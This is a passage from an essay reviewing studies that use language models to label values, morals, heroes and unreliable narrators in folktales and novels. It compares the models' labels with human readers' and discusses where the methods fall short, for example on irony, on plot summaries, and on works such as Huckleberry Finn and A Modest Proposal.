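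They suggest that authority and purity had the worst results because these foundations depend most on local codes, such as who counts as an authority. The human readers also agreed least on those two. This is a difficulty for research on how cultures differ, where these two foundations are often of most interest.

Mitran and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's answer exactly matched at least one of the five readers' on 70 per cent of questions, and came within one point of at least one reader's on 97 per cent. This is a very lenient test. On one question the readers gave 5, 1, 3, 3 and 3, so any possible answer would have been within one point of at least one reader's.

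### Too much morality

The readers mostly gave low ratings, because only a handful of the questions apply to a typical story. The models rated moral content higher than the readers did, by an average of 0.94 points for Gemma 2 and 0.35 for GPT-4o.

To correct for this, Mitran and colleagues calculated how far a model's ratings exceeded the readers' on average for each foundation, then subtracted that amount from all the model's ratings for that foundation. This makes the model's average match the readers' on the validation stories. But it shifts every story's rating by the same amount, so the order of the stories stays the same and the correlation for authority is still 0.318.

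Individual stories can even get worse. Mitran and colleagues describe a tale in which a spoiled princess demands everything her parents own, including their crowns, and then banishes them. She gets stuck inside the king's heavy crown, a fairy rescues her, and she learns compassion by working for the fairy and making gifts for her parents. The readers' average for caring about others was 3, and GPT-4o's rating was 1. For betrayal, the readers averaged 2.2 and GPT-4o gave 5. Over all 15 questions, GPT-4o's ratings were slightly *lower* than the readers', by about 0.17 points, so subtracting anything would take them further away. (Mitran and colleagues picked this tale to illustrate disagreement, and it may not be typical.)

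In the princess's case, GPT-4o exaggerated most of the vices and understated the virtues. If it did this across the collection, subtracting one number per foundation would not correct the imbalance between virtues and vices. It also would not correct any regional differences in the model's errors. Only 32 of the folktales are South American and 76 are African, so a sample of 50 stories could include too few of either to show whether the model's excess is larger for those tales.

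The correction also doesn't change which foundations are counted as present in a story. Mitran and colleagues count a foundation as present if any of its questions scores above 2. GPT-4o answers in whole numbers, so the lowest qualifying score is 3, which is still above 2 after subtracting 0.35. The same is true for any reduction smaller than a full point. An auditor who only wanted averages for a corpus could correct them with better statistics and a larger human sample, but that wouldn't fix the labels on particular stories.

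All of this assumes that the readers were right and the model wrong. Skorski and Landowska (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *Beyond Human Judgment*. They compared three large language models with almost 700 annotators on tweets, news and Reddit comments, and used a statistical model to infer the most likely true labels from everyone's answers, allowing for how reliable each annotator seemed. Against these labels, people missed 52.7 per cent of the moral content on average and the language models missed 19.4 per cent, though the language models raised more false alarms (16.1 per cent against 10.1).

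An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts where the models had found much more than people had, and sided with the models on most of them. One post asked whether Macron should "dispose of the Algerian dictator". No annotator had marked anything, while Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, marked care, fairness and authority. The post plainly challenges authority, but the model inferred the concern for the Algerians' welfare, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the label should include it.

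Human standards also shift with training. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), a study of passages that use moral values to argue a point, had five people label the same 150 passages with the same instructions. The two student assistants, who had been on the project for a few months, marked 23 to 24 per cent as moralizing. The three people who had been on it for more than a year averaged 38 per cent. Mitran and colleagues' readers were also students, so their caution could explain part of GPT-4o's 0.35-point excess. But the experienced project members may have learned to see what they were looking for, so their higher figure isn't necessarily correct.

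Models also differ in how much they over-attribute values. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) had two models mark which of Schwartz's ten values appeared in 588 short lessons that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o found no value in 35.9 per cent of the lessons, compared with only 4.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the two models ranked the values by frequency in much the same order, with a rho of 0.867. So changing the annotator model may alter the share of texts labelled with a given value without affecting which of two values is more common.

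### Heroes who do wrong

People and models agree more closely on the hero-to-villain rating than on any other part of the method. The rating partly reflects endorsement, since a tale that presents its main character as a hero is generally meant to put the audience on that character's side.

But a character's hero rating doesn't show which of his values the tale endorses. In Charles Perrault's *Puss in Boots*, the cat lies to a king about his master's rank, threatens farm workers until they back up the lie, and eats an ogre to take the ogre's castle. He ends the tale as a great lord. A careful annotator would give him a 5 for cheating or lying, a high score for causing harm, and a 4 or 5 as a hero. Those scores fit at least three readings. The tale might present lying as admirable, cleverness as admirable and the lies as a harmless part of it, or the cat's devotion to his master as admirable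 and the rest as forgivable. A researcher studying whether children's stories endorse deceit would need to know which reading is right.

A single rating also can't show how a character changes. The tale clearly portrays the princess's actions unfavorably at the start and favorably at the end. Readers gave her an average of 3, the middle of the scale, and GPT-4o gave her a 2. A character portrayed neither favorably nor unfavorably could also get a 3.

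The rating also doesn't distinguish the narrator's view of a character from the implied author's. Huck Finn, as narrator, describes himself as wicked, but on the usual reading the implied author admires him. One annotator might report the first view and another the second. Such conflicts are probably rarer in folktales, where the narrator is usually an anonymous voice whose judgements the audience can take at face value. This is one reason to be careful about assuming that the good agreement on this rating would carry over to novels.

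It's also hard to tell whether GPT-4o was rating how the story portrayed a character or only how the character behaved. Across the folktales, its hero ratings rose with its ratings for good conduct, with a correlation of 0.68. Mitran and colleagues interpret this as good characters behaving well, and in many folktales they do. But a model that ignored the portrayal and gave well-behaved characters high hero ratings would produce much the same pattern. Cases where portrayal and conduct differ, such as the cat's, would help separate the two explanations. Mitran and colleagues don't report how many there were or how well the model and the readers agreed on them.

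### What the folktales showed

GPT-4o found at least one foundation in 98.6 per cent of the tales and three or more in 76.8 per cent. Care was the most common, in 2,407 tales, followed by authority in 2,095, purity in 1,785, fairness in 1,690 and loyalty in 1,142. A tale about a murderer counts towards care, because one of the care questions is about causing harm. These counts are probably too high, since a foundation counts as present if the model overrates just one of its questions.

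The foundations also tended to occur together. Characters who cared for others usually acted fairly too (a correlation of 0.68), and those who cheated often betrayed someone (0.59). Mitran and colleagues acknowledge that much of the variation reflects whether a character is generally good or bad. In a tale of 1,900 words, one event may also determine the answers to several questions. Harm and cruelty, for example, come under different foundations but often describe the same act.

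Respect and disrespect for authority were almost uncorrelated (−0.10), as were loyalty and betrayal (−0.08). This makes sense, since a character can obey her father and defy the king. A low score for respect is therefore a poor guide to disrespect, so anyone using the method needs to ask about both sides of each pair.

An earlier study of folktales by Winston Wu, Lu Wang and Rada Mihalcea counted words from a dictionary and found that the tales focus more on virtue than on vice. Mitran and colleagues point out that the top words for authority in that study included "father", "emperor" and "servant". Fathers and emperors are common in folktales, whether or not other characters respect them. GPT-4o rated 54.6 per cent of main characters as positive, 26.0 per cent as neutral and 19.4 per cent as negative, a modest tilt towards positive characters.

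Mitran and colleagues found no consistent lean towards positive content for the foundations themselves. The estimated effect was positive (0.251) but not statistically significant (p = 0.209), and it varied a good deal between foundations. They take this as evidence against the earlier claim, but it is weak evidence because the estimate is in effect an average over only five foundations, and a test that small can easily miss a real effect.

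About a third of the regional averages differed significantly from the average for all the tales, far more than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Asian and Slavic tales scored higher on good conduct across most foundations, including respect for authority, while African and Oceanic tales scored higher on several kinds of bad conduct. But the hero ratings showed no significant regional differences.

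If both results hold, African and Oceanic main characters behave worse than those from other regions but rate just as highly as heroes. Trickster tales would produce this pattern, and Africa has a famous tradition of them. But the samples are small enough that chance could have hidden a difference in the hero ratings, and GPT-4o could be misjudging conduct in tales from traditions it knows less well. Mitran and colleagues advise considerable caution about particular regions. These tales would still be the first place to look in a study of endorsement, because a count of bad conduct alone would make them seem to recommend it.

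### Using Schwartz's values instead

*Values That Are Explicitly Present in Fairy Tales* (Morollon Diaz-Faes, Ribeiro Murteira and Ruskov, 2024) also labels folktales, applying Schwartz's ten values to 90 tales, 30 each from German, Italian and Portuguese collections. The researchers listed words connected with each value, marked every occurrence, and compared how the three traditions used them. Benevolence, conformity and universalism seemed to be common to all three. The method covers only values that the text names, so it misses the kindness of a character who shares her last crust without comment. It also counts a negation as a mention of the value, so hatred and "not loving" both count as signs that a tale is concerned with love.

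A language model could judge the sharing itself if it can tell the ten values apart. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. Most came from collections of messages that were on sensitive topics or that someone had judged inappropriate, and none was chosen as fiction. Each model had to name a text's main value and two alternatives.

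Twenty models put the right value first 68.3 per cent of the time and in their top three 89.2 per cent of the time. The best, Google's Gemma 4 26B, put it first 85.9 per cent of the time. A value counted as right if two other models had already agreed on it. Those two agreed on only about a third of the texts they both labelled, so the test favoured clear cases. Even so, when two people labelled each text, they chose the same value only 62.4 per cent of the time.

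About half of the errors were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as the models' general tendency to choose certain labels would explain. In many of the confused pairs, the models mostly mistook one value for the other and less often the reverse.

| True value | Label the models gave | How often | How often the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
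| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Universalism is concern for everyone's welfare, and benevolence is concern for people close to you. The first row shows that a demand for equal treatment was often labeled as ordinary kindness. In a corpus of stories, this would make justice look rarer than it is and kindness more common. These confusions don't cancel out in a large count, as they roughly would if they were equally common in both directions. In the test, they made the values that Schwartz groups as openness to change look 4.9 percentage points more common than they were.

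The pattern of errors also varied between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. Models from the same company were no more alike in their mistakes than models from different companies, so a team can't use another model's error rates to correct its own results.

Chetvergov and colleagues required a single main value, while Mitran and colleagues asked about each kind of conduct separately. A model that must choose one value can't report all ten in every text, but it has to pick between closely related values, and any value that comes second isn't counted. Separate questions let the princess be both selfish and, later, caring, but they let the model find some of every kind of conduct in a tale. The forced choice also records only the text's value, not who holds it, which Chetvergov and colleagues leave for future work.

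### Characters in longer works

A novel has too many characters, and too much happens to each of them, for one set of ratings to be informative. *LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) presents a software package that processes a long text in pieces, by default about 500 tokens each. For each piece, a model lists what the characters do, say, think and conspicuously fail to do, and infers personality traits from each entry. The package then finds names that may belong to the same character, and the researcher confirms the matches. Finally, the researcher checks a random sample of entries against the text.

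Personality traits aren't values, but a researcher can define other characteristics for a model to score. In one demonstration, Rosenbusch had a model score the characters in *Pride and Prejudice* on how strongly they favoured a hierarchy between social groups, which is close to Schwartz's value of power. Recording each action separately would also suit a character like the princess, who banishes her parents and later gives gifts, because each act would get its own entry.

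In a demonstration of the package on *The Simpsons Movie*, the human judge rated 95 of 100 entries completely correct. This check is less demanding than having readers rate a story independently, because the judge saw each entry before deciding on it, which makes agreement easier. The check also ignores anything the model left out. When Rosenbusch divided *Pride and Prejudice* into the default pieces, the model produced 1,981 entries, and when he gave it whole chapters, it produced 578. The accuracy of 50 entries from each did not differ significantly. Either the model missed a great deal when it read whole chapters, or it added trivial entries when it read the shorter pieces, and the check doesn't show which happened.

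For that novel, the choice made little difference. Among the ten most prominent characters, those who favoured hierarchy tended to be less agreeable, with a correlation of −0.74 using short pieces and −0.82 using chapters.

Splitting a story into short pieces causes more errors when a later part changes the meaning of an earlier one. Rosenbusch gives the example of Severus Snape, whose behaviour in the early Harry Potter books looks evil but turns out to have other motives. A model reading 500 tokens at a time will label him malicious in each early scene, and averaging the scenes will not correct this. The package allows users to give the model the book's title, which may help with a series this famous because the model's training data probably covers the ending. For an unknown novel, the model would have to revisit the early entries after reading the ending, and the package has no step for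 that.

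## The lesson a story teaches, according to readers and to models

Of the things researchers have asked language models to extract from stories, the moral comes closest to what a work endorses. A hero rating can't show whether *Puss in Boots* endorses the cat's lies, but a question about the tale's lesson might. A reader who answers "cleverness is rewarded" and one who answers "devotion to your master is rewarded" have different views of what the tale endorses.

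*Story Morals* (Hobson, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and defines a story's moral as whatever broad lesson about the world "the narrator wishes to impart". Elsewhere, the paper describes the lesson as reflecting the author's beliefs, the storyteller's intentions, or what a film director was trying to say. These usually match in a folktale, but in *Huckleberry Finn* the narrator and the implied author disagree. An annotator who applied the definition literally would record the novel as a warning against helping Jim. Most people would ignore the definition and give the work's lesson instead. The labels would then record the narrator's judgement for some stories and the implied author's for others, and nobody using the data could tell which.

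### Nine questions

Hobson and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, nine questions in a fixed order. The model had to summarise the story, name the protagonist, say whether that character was a hero, a villain or a victim, name the antagonist, give the central topic, and rate the story from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). It then gave the moral in one sentence and completed two templates, "___ is good behavior" and "___ is bad behavior". Hobson and colleagues intended the early questions to make the model work through the story before generalising from it.

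The model wrote a story's moral in free form instead of choosing from a fixed list of values. This is an advantage because the model could explicitly give "one person may own another" as the moral.

The test set had 144 texts, averaging 839 words. Most weren't fiction, since 64 were political news reports and 16 were personal stories from Reddit. The rest were 32 folktales, 16 summaries of novels and 16 summaries of films or television episodes, so the folktales were the only fiction anyone read in full. Six undergraduates each wrote a moral for every English text, and four Mandarin speakers each wrote one for every Chinese text, for a total of 800 morals.

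The students could give different lessons for the same story. In one folktale, a king questions four people accused of stealing a camel, is impressed by how much they have noticed, and makes them his ministers. One student wrote that benevolent leadership brings good results, another that a ruler must be just, and a third that "intelligence will be rewarded". Hobson and colleagues count all three as correct, although two are about the king and one is about the accused.

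### How alike the morals were

Hobson and colleagues used sentence embeddings to compare morals that share no words. An embedding model turns a sentence into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. Sentences with similar meanings should have similar directions. The score below is the cosine of the angle between two directions, multiplied by 100. The pairs come from the study's examples.

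| One moral | Another moral | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work will pay off in the end | Hard work pays off | 88 |
| The truth is worth fighting for | Seeking the truth is important | 77 |
| Loyalty to your loved ones will be rewarded | Justice prevails against tyranny | 21 |

On this measure, the morals two people wrote for the same story had a median similarity of 25. The median was 37 between a person's moral and GPT-4's, and 84 between two runs of GPT-4. The numbers differed on the other measures, but the order of the three comparisons was the same. Two students who read the same text therefore typically wrote morals hardly more alike than the pair in the bottom row.

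GPT-4 was closer to the students than they were to one another, as any answer near the middle of a scattered group would be. If every pair of readers has a similarity of *s*, the average direction of a large group has a similarity of about √*s* with each reader. With *s* at 0.25, that is 0.50, so a model that always found the exact middle would score about 50 without fully agreeing with anybody. GPT-4 scored 37, which is between an ordinary reader and the middle. Wu and Piper found the same advantage for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they also interpret it as the models approximating the centre of many human answers.

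GPT-4 may reach the middle partly by hedging. Hobson and colleagues noticed that it often put two themes into one moral, such as kindness and courage, which gives it some overlap with a student who chose either. The two templates provide a rough check, because they left room for only a word or phrase. There the lead disappeared on the same measure. GPT-4 scored 27 against the students' 28 for good behaviour, and 21 against 23 for bad. (It kept its lead on one older measure, which averages the embeddings of single words.)

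The 84 is mostly a result of the settings. Hobson and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next token almost every time. An auditor who ran it six times would get nearly the same reading each time, but readings from six students would vary much more.

### A clear winner without agreement

Similar morals aren't necessarily good ones, so Hobson and colleagues also asked crowd workers to pick the most applicable of three morals for each text, one from GPT-4 and two from students. Three workers voted on each text. GPT-4's moral got at least two votes for 68 per cent of the texts, compared with the 26 per cent expected from random voting. But the workers agreed with each other only about as often as chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa (which extends kappa to more than two annotators) of 0.01.

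Both results make sense if the workers shared a taste for GPT-4's kind of moral but had no shared view about which moral suited which story. If each worker picked GPT-4's moral 63 per cent of the time, whatever the story, and otherwise picked one of the students' morals at random, GPT-4 would win a majority for 69 per cent of texts. All three workers would agree on 26 per cent of texts and all three would differ on 13 per cent. The published figures are 68, 27 and 14 per cent. Kappa is close to zero here because it discounts agreement that comes from everybody favouring the same option.

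Hobson and colleagues say that the workers, who had no instructions about what makes a good moral, seemed to like explicit ones. GPT-4 tended to state causes and effects, as in "The pursuit of vengeance can lead to complex alliances and conflicts", while the students wrote maxims such as "Stay true to your convictions".

The vote is decent evidence that people find GPT-4's morals acceptable, since a majority called its moral the *least* applicable for only 11 per cent of texts. It is poor evidence that most readers would draw the same moral from any particular story, and even weaker evidence that the work endorses that moral. If a story presents revenge as satisfying, a worker might well prefer "vengeance leads to conflict" to "revenge is sweet" because it sounds wiser. The worker would then be voting for the model's misreading of exactly the kind of story an auditor wants to find.

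A better test includes some morals that are certainly wrong. Wu and Piper collected over 2,100 choices between pairs of morals from readers of 14 languages, and included some morals written for a different story. Readers strongly preferred morals written for the right story, so they weren't judging on style alone, though they sometimes chose one from the wrong story. They also slightly preferred morals by people from their own country and language. Readers still preferred GPT-4o's morals to every kind of human moral, including those written about the same story by people from their own culture. The test can identify a moral that doesn't belong to the story, but not which of two fitting morals is closer to what the story endorses.

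### Turning morals into counts

To count morals across a corpus, an audit must first sort millions of free-form sentences into categories. Hobson and colleagues derived their categories from the morals themselves. They had GPT-4 write morals for 1,760 folktales, converted the morals to embeddings and grouped the ones that were close together. The morals formed clusters about themes such as greed, courage and justice, whereas grouping the full texts of the tales in the same way produced clusters about kings and daughters, or about hens.

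The templates produced the most useful groups for studying endorsement, because GPT-4 had to label each kind of conduct good or bad. The largest group of good behaviours, with 316 tales, was about perseverance in adversity. Another 67 tales were grouped under cleverness or ingenuity as good behaviour, while deception and revenge formed a group of bad behaviours. This separates cleverness from deception, which the cat's hero rating did not do. Hobson and colleagues also found that morals about cleverness were more common among the African tales than expected by chance, which fits the trickster pattern in Mitran and colleagues' ratings. But there were only 57 African tales, and nobody checked whether GPT-4 had labelled the tricks correctly. The templates also sometimes gave poor results, such as "Exposing deceit is risky behavior", which was listed among the good behaviours.

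The other approach is to label each moral with values from a fixed list, as Wu and Piper did. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, one for each of 14 language-country pairs, such as Portuguese and Brazil. They machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages and had three people from the matching country write a moral for each version. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote another 392 morals between them. The same two models then marked which of Schwartz's ten values each moral expressed.

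| Annotator model | Human morals with no value | Model-written morals with no value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

Changing the annotator changed the figure for human morals about sevenfold and cut the difference between people and models from 33 percentage points to under 5. The results differed this much even though the annotators agreed on 85.3 per cent of the individual yes-or-no labels. No human labelled the values in these morals, so there is no standard for judging which annotator model was more accurate.

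Both annotators found that model-written morals express Schwartz's values more often than human-written ones, and some examples suggest why. After reading about the Korean novel *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly*, a Dutch-speaking reader wrote "Fate always finds you", and it's hard to say which of the ten values that expresses. One of GPT-4o's morals for the same book put selfless love and sacrifice above survival, which plainly expresses benevolence.

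Part of the gap may come from how Wu and Piper collected the morals. They asked people for the story's central lesson, but told the models that the moral should reflect values that were important and "widely accepted in your culture". A model that followed this instruction would name widely shared values more often than a person who never received it. They also discarded and replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked too much like a model's. This was a sensible precaution against chatbot use, but it may have removed morals from some people who simply write that way. Their similarity comparisons came out the same with the discarded morals put back.

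In those comparisons, the larger models also gave much the same moral in every language, more so than people did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages. The models overused values that were common in the human morals, such as security and benevolence, and underused rarer ones such as power and hedonism. An audit based on such morals would make a corpus look more uniform and wholesome than readers find it. GPT-4o's tendency to see too much morality in folktale characters would add to this bias.

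*Evaluating Large Language Models for Narrative Topic Labeling* (Piper and Wu, 2025) found minimal variation between models that labelled what narrative passages were about. Models seem to differ much more in what they count as a value or a stance. For *Novels See Only Politics Changed By Facts*, an informal post on Overcoming Bias, the blogger asked three chatbots which of 240 famous novels had a main character who supported or opposed a social movement. ChatGPT found 9, Gemini 35 and Claude 180. They judged that the character's stance changed during the novel in 5, 15 and 119 of these, or 56, 43 and 66 per cent. The totals differed twentyfold, but the percentages were fairly close. Comparisons within one model's labels may therefore be safer than totals, though nine novels are too few to prove it and the post reports no human check.

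### Plot summaries in place of novels

Piper (2025), in *Towards a perspectival moral history of the novel using LLMs*, extended the method to more than 9,000 novels of the 20th and 21st centuries, using their Wikipedia plot summaries rather than their full texts. He converted the morals into keywords, linked keywords that occurred together, and looked for groups of related morals that he could compare over time.

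He also assigned prompts to the summaries at random, because the morals a model gives can vary in meaning with the prompt's wording. Suppose one wording tends to produce morals about courage. If every summary of a recent novel got that wording, courage would seem to be on the rise. Random assignment spreads the effect evenly over the decades, so it can't create a trend. It doesn't help with a bias that every wording shares, or with one that comes from the summaries. Wikipedia's editors wrote all of them this century, including those for novels from the 1920s, and may describe an old book by what matters to readers now.

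Summaries are short and include the ending, so a model that reads one won't label Severus Snape a villain on the basis of an early scene alone. But a summary has its own narrator, usually a neutral one. It might say that Huck decides to help Jim even though he believes he will go to hell for it. That keeps the decision and the belief but loses Huck's voice, his "awful thoughts, and awful words", and the list of Jim's kindnesses just before Huck tears up the letter. A reader of the summary relies on the summariser to interpret irony that a reader of the novel would have to notice, and if the summariser missed it, nothing in the summary will correct the mistake.

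Summaries lose the narrator's judgement most, because they leave out the narrator and most of the narrator's comments. They preserve the implied author's judgement only as the summariser understood it. Wu and Piper acknowledge that the morals in their study may not reflect the full novels, and that summaries may account for some of the flattening they found. None of these studies compared morals drawn from a novel with morals drawn from its summary.

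*Llamas Don't Understand Fiction* (Graciotti, Pannach and colleagues, 2025) compared full stories with summaries as input for a simpler task. Two open models with 70 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, had to find the deaths in 59 pieces of fan fiction based on Greek myths and name the victim, the killer and the manner of each death. They worked from the full story, a general summary that the model had written, or a summary written specifically to report deaths.

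| Input | Llama 3.1, fully correct | DeepSeek-R1, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full story | 20% | 22% |
| General summary | 12% | 10% |
| Summary focused on deaths | 25% | 19% |

A general summary cut the share of fully correct answers roughly in half. When a model working from either kind of summary got a death partly right, it usually got the manner of death wrong, which Graciotti and colleagues suggest a summariser treats as a minor detail. Summaries are likely to preserve a narrator's tone no better, since tone also depends on how events are told rather than what happens. The focused summaries give some hope that a summariser told to preserve every comment by the narrator would keep more of the information needed to label endorsement.

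Given full stories, the models did worse on longer ones and often failed when a character reported the death in direct speech. They also reported some false deaths because of prior knowledge of the myths, a risk with fan fiction that changes the original plot. For the same reason, a model asked for the moral of a famous novel might repeat the standard classroom answer regardless of the text it was given. Using a summary wouldn't prevent this, since the title or the characters' names could be enough to identify the book.

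### More than one right moral

Some researchers avoid the variety in people's answers by choosing one correct answer in advance. *A Corpus for Understanding and Generating Moral Stories* (2022) includes a fable in which a sick stag starves because his visitors eat all his food. A model must choose among five morals, and the "true answer" is that good will is worth nothing without good acts. "Don't trust strangers" counts as wrong, but a reader could defend it, since the visitors' greed kills the stag.

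Other answers really are wrong. The same collection has a story about a cat that reads and a clever mouse, followed by two morals that differ by one word. In one, an intelligent person should not *think* that others are illiterate, and in the other, an intelligent person should not *forget* that they are. The model chose the second, which reverses the lesson. *MORABLES* (2025), a set of tests based on fables, includes a prompt for writing a moral from only part of a story. Such morals would make good wrong answers because they could fit the beginning but miss how the ending changes the lesson.

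Accepting several morals for a story still requires rejecting those that can't be defended. Accepting more than one matters for endorsement because defensible morals can imply opposite judgments of the same conduct. Wu and Piper give the example of Aesop's ant, which works hard and refuses to share its food with the grasshopper. One reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those with resources should share. The first moral implies approval of the ant's conduct, while the second implies disapproval of at least part of it.

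Some stories may not have a clear lesson. Gittel (2026), in *Implicit Messages of Narratives and Evaluative Text Structures*, argues that a story's implicit message depends on its patterns of evaluation and opposition. He annotated these patterns by hand in 35 literary narratives and used them to predict which narratives had a clear message, with an accuracy above 0.85. The sample is small, but the approach suggests that labels for who judges whom could help an auditor decide whether to ask for a moral. Hobson and colleagues let GPT-4 answer "none" when a story had no antagonist but gave it no such option for the moral, so every story got one.

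An audit that accepts several readings of a story has to choose how to count the stories that endorse a value. Suppose that 30 per cent of the readers of each of 1,000 stories think the story justifies revenge, and the rest think it condemns revenge. If a model labels each story with only its most common reading, the audit will find no stories that endorse revenge. Adding up the readers' shares gives the equivalent of 300 endorsing stories, and counting every story that a substantial minority reads as an endorsement gives all 1,000. All three totals are accurate, but they measure different things. The second or third may be more informative for training data, though which reading a model picks up in training is a separate question.

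Estimating those shares requires some account of how readers respond. Mire, Antoniak and colleagues (2025), in *Social Story Frames*, offer one for stories that people tell on Reddit. They had GPT-4o write inferences that members of a particular online community might plausibly make about a story, given the conversation around it, and then trained a smaller model to do the same. The inferences cover ten kinds of response. Four of these bear on endorsement:

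- what the reader thinks the author is trying to do with the story;
- what moral the reader draws;
- how the reader judges the characters;
- whether the reader supports or opposes the opinions it implies.

Separating what readers think an author recommends from whether they agree with it lets a record show that readers understood the recommendation and rejected it, which a single moral can't do. It also replaces a claim about the author's mind with one that researchers can check by asking readers. Mire and colleagues did this in two surveys with 382 American participants in total. Participants rated the inferences plausible at least 94 per cent of the time, and somewhat or very likely at least 78 per cent of the time.

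But a plausible response may not be a common one. Both morals about the ant would pass this test whether readers split evenly or nine to one. The participants were also imagining how a community would react, since Mire and colleagues couldn't practically survey members of more than 50 communities. Applying the method to fiction would take further work, because the person telling a story on Reddit is usually both its author and its narrator. The audience would also be harder to specify, because a reader of *Huckleberry Finn* in 1885 and a reader today may respond differently to the same chapter. An auditor would have to decide whose response the label should predict.

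## When a work does not endorse its narrator

In Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), the narrator recommends that poor Irish families sell their babies as meat. He works out the costs, lists the advantages and seems pleased with the idea. An annotator model that took his proposal literally would record that the text endorses eating children. Most readers conclude that Swift was attacking people who treated the Irish poor as livestock, but the narrator never says so.

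Works that do not endorse their narrator are the hardest test of an endorsement label, because the narrator's words express approval of what the work condemns. They are also the most informative, because only they can show whether a model has identified the implied author's judgement separately from the narrator's. When the two judgements agree, as they usually do in folktales, a model that copies the narrator's judgement into both fields will get both right. Works where they disagree are probably a small share of most collections, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still have a good average score.

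Booth called a narrator reliable if he speaks or acts in accordance with the norms of the work, and unreliable if he doesn't. By that definition Huck is unreliable when he describes helping Jim as wicked, even though he is trying to be honest.

### A collection of unreliable narrators

In *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025) present TUNA (Texts with Unreliable Narrators), which they believe is the first labelled collection for this task. It has 817 first-person texts in English: 499 snippets of fiction from Project Gutenberg, 106 blog posts, 112 Reddit posts whose writers ask whether they behaved badly, and 100 hotel reviews.

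Brei and colleagues found Booth's definition too vague to apply, so they took three kinds of unreliability from a later scheme by the narratologist Per Krogh Hansen. Annotators gave each text a separate label for each kind.

| Kind | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-narrational | The narrator shows a "verbal tic", such as hedging, digressing, sounding defensive, or admitting to a bias or a poor memory | "It was so long ago, it's hard to remember" |
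| Inter-narrational | Another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator recalls an unreliable past self and shows no sign of having changed | A man is about to accept a firm's wonderful offer when he hears a judge call its representatives scammers |
| Inter-textual | The narrator fits a stock character: a naïf, a madman, a pícaro (a cunning rogue) or a clown (who recasts events in a new light) | Huck, a naïf, wonders why he should learn to do right when doing wrong is less trouble |

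The Huck passage is from the chapter 16 episode that Bennett discussed. The examples of the other three stock characters are also from classics: Gogol's mad clerk, Defoe's Moll Flanders and Sterne's Tristram Shandy.

The ten annotators had, or were studying for, degrees in English literature. At least two of them read each text, and they discussed any labels they disagreed on. Brei and colleagues estimate that the work took 172 hours. Before those discussions, Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for the first kind, 0.71 for the second and 0.73 for the third. These values are much higher than the agreement of 0.44 among Mitran and colleagues' folktale readers, although the two studies used different measures.

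### How the models did

Brei and colleagues tested four open language models (Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 medium) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and o3-mini). In the zero-shot setting, a model received only the definitions. In the few-shot settings, it also received one or three examples of each label. They also fine-tuned the four open models on 373 of the fiction snippets, and in one version began training with the snippets that seemed to fit the fewest labels. They tested every model on the other 126 snippets and on all the blog posts, Reddit posts and reviews.

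The table gives the best model's macro-F1 in each setting, averaged over the four types of text. The first column gives the score a program would get by giving every text the same label, which can be calculated from the number of texts with each label.

| Kind | Same label every time | Zero-shot | One example per label | Three examples per label | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, easy texts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
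| Intra-narrational | 41 | 60 | 64 | 61 | 56 | 57 |
| Inter-narrational | 26 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 36 | 34 |
| Inter-textual | 11 | 29 | 31 | 28 | 26 | 30 |

Brei and colleagues conclude that stock characters were the hardest kind, since recognising them takes the most inference. The raw scores support this, but the stock-character task has five possible labels and the first task has only two, so lower scores were likely anyway. Compared with the program that never reads the text, the models gained least on the inter-narrational task. Fine-tuned Mistral scored 25.75 on it, almost exactly what the program would get by always answering "none", and had probably learned to do the same. That answer is right for 89 per cent of the 126 fiction snippets in the test, because only 14 had either sign of inter-narrational unreliability.

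Fine-tuning also didn't help every model. On verbal tics, the larger Llama scored 54 with only the definitions, 64 with one example per label, and 51 after fine-tuning. The only reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 42 with only the definitions, one point above the program.

Brei and colleagues asked for explanations of the wrong answers and found that models often labeled a narrator a "madman" for describing emotions. Models also reported contradictions that they had only predicted another character would make. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and most are small, so today's best models may do much better.

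### Why the labels don't measure endorsement

A perfect score on TUNA wouldn't show that a model can tell what a work endorses. In his chapter 31 monologue, Huck judges that he has done wrong. By Booth's definition, he is an unreliable narrator there because the norms of Twain's novel contradict that judgment. He would be reliable if a defender of slavery reused the monologue in a cautionary tale whose norms supported that judgment. TUNA's labels for the monologue would be the same in both books, because Brei and colleagues told annotators to use only the text in front of them.

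The labels also don't record what a narrator is wrong about. In the note on the Huck passage, the annotator mentions "a lamentable social condition" and says that Huck doesn't understand his surroundings, but doesn't mention slavery. Someone who thought Huck should have turned Jim in could also call him a naïf.

Some of the labelled narrators seem to share the norms of their texts. One reviewer disliked a hotel that a friend had recommended, and he is labelled as contradicted by another character. A blogger whose grandfather is dying wonders how her grandmother can bear to say goodbye, and the blogger is labelled a "madman" because her emotions are strong. These writers mean what they say, and nothing in the posts suggests that readers should reject it.

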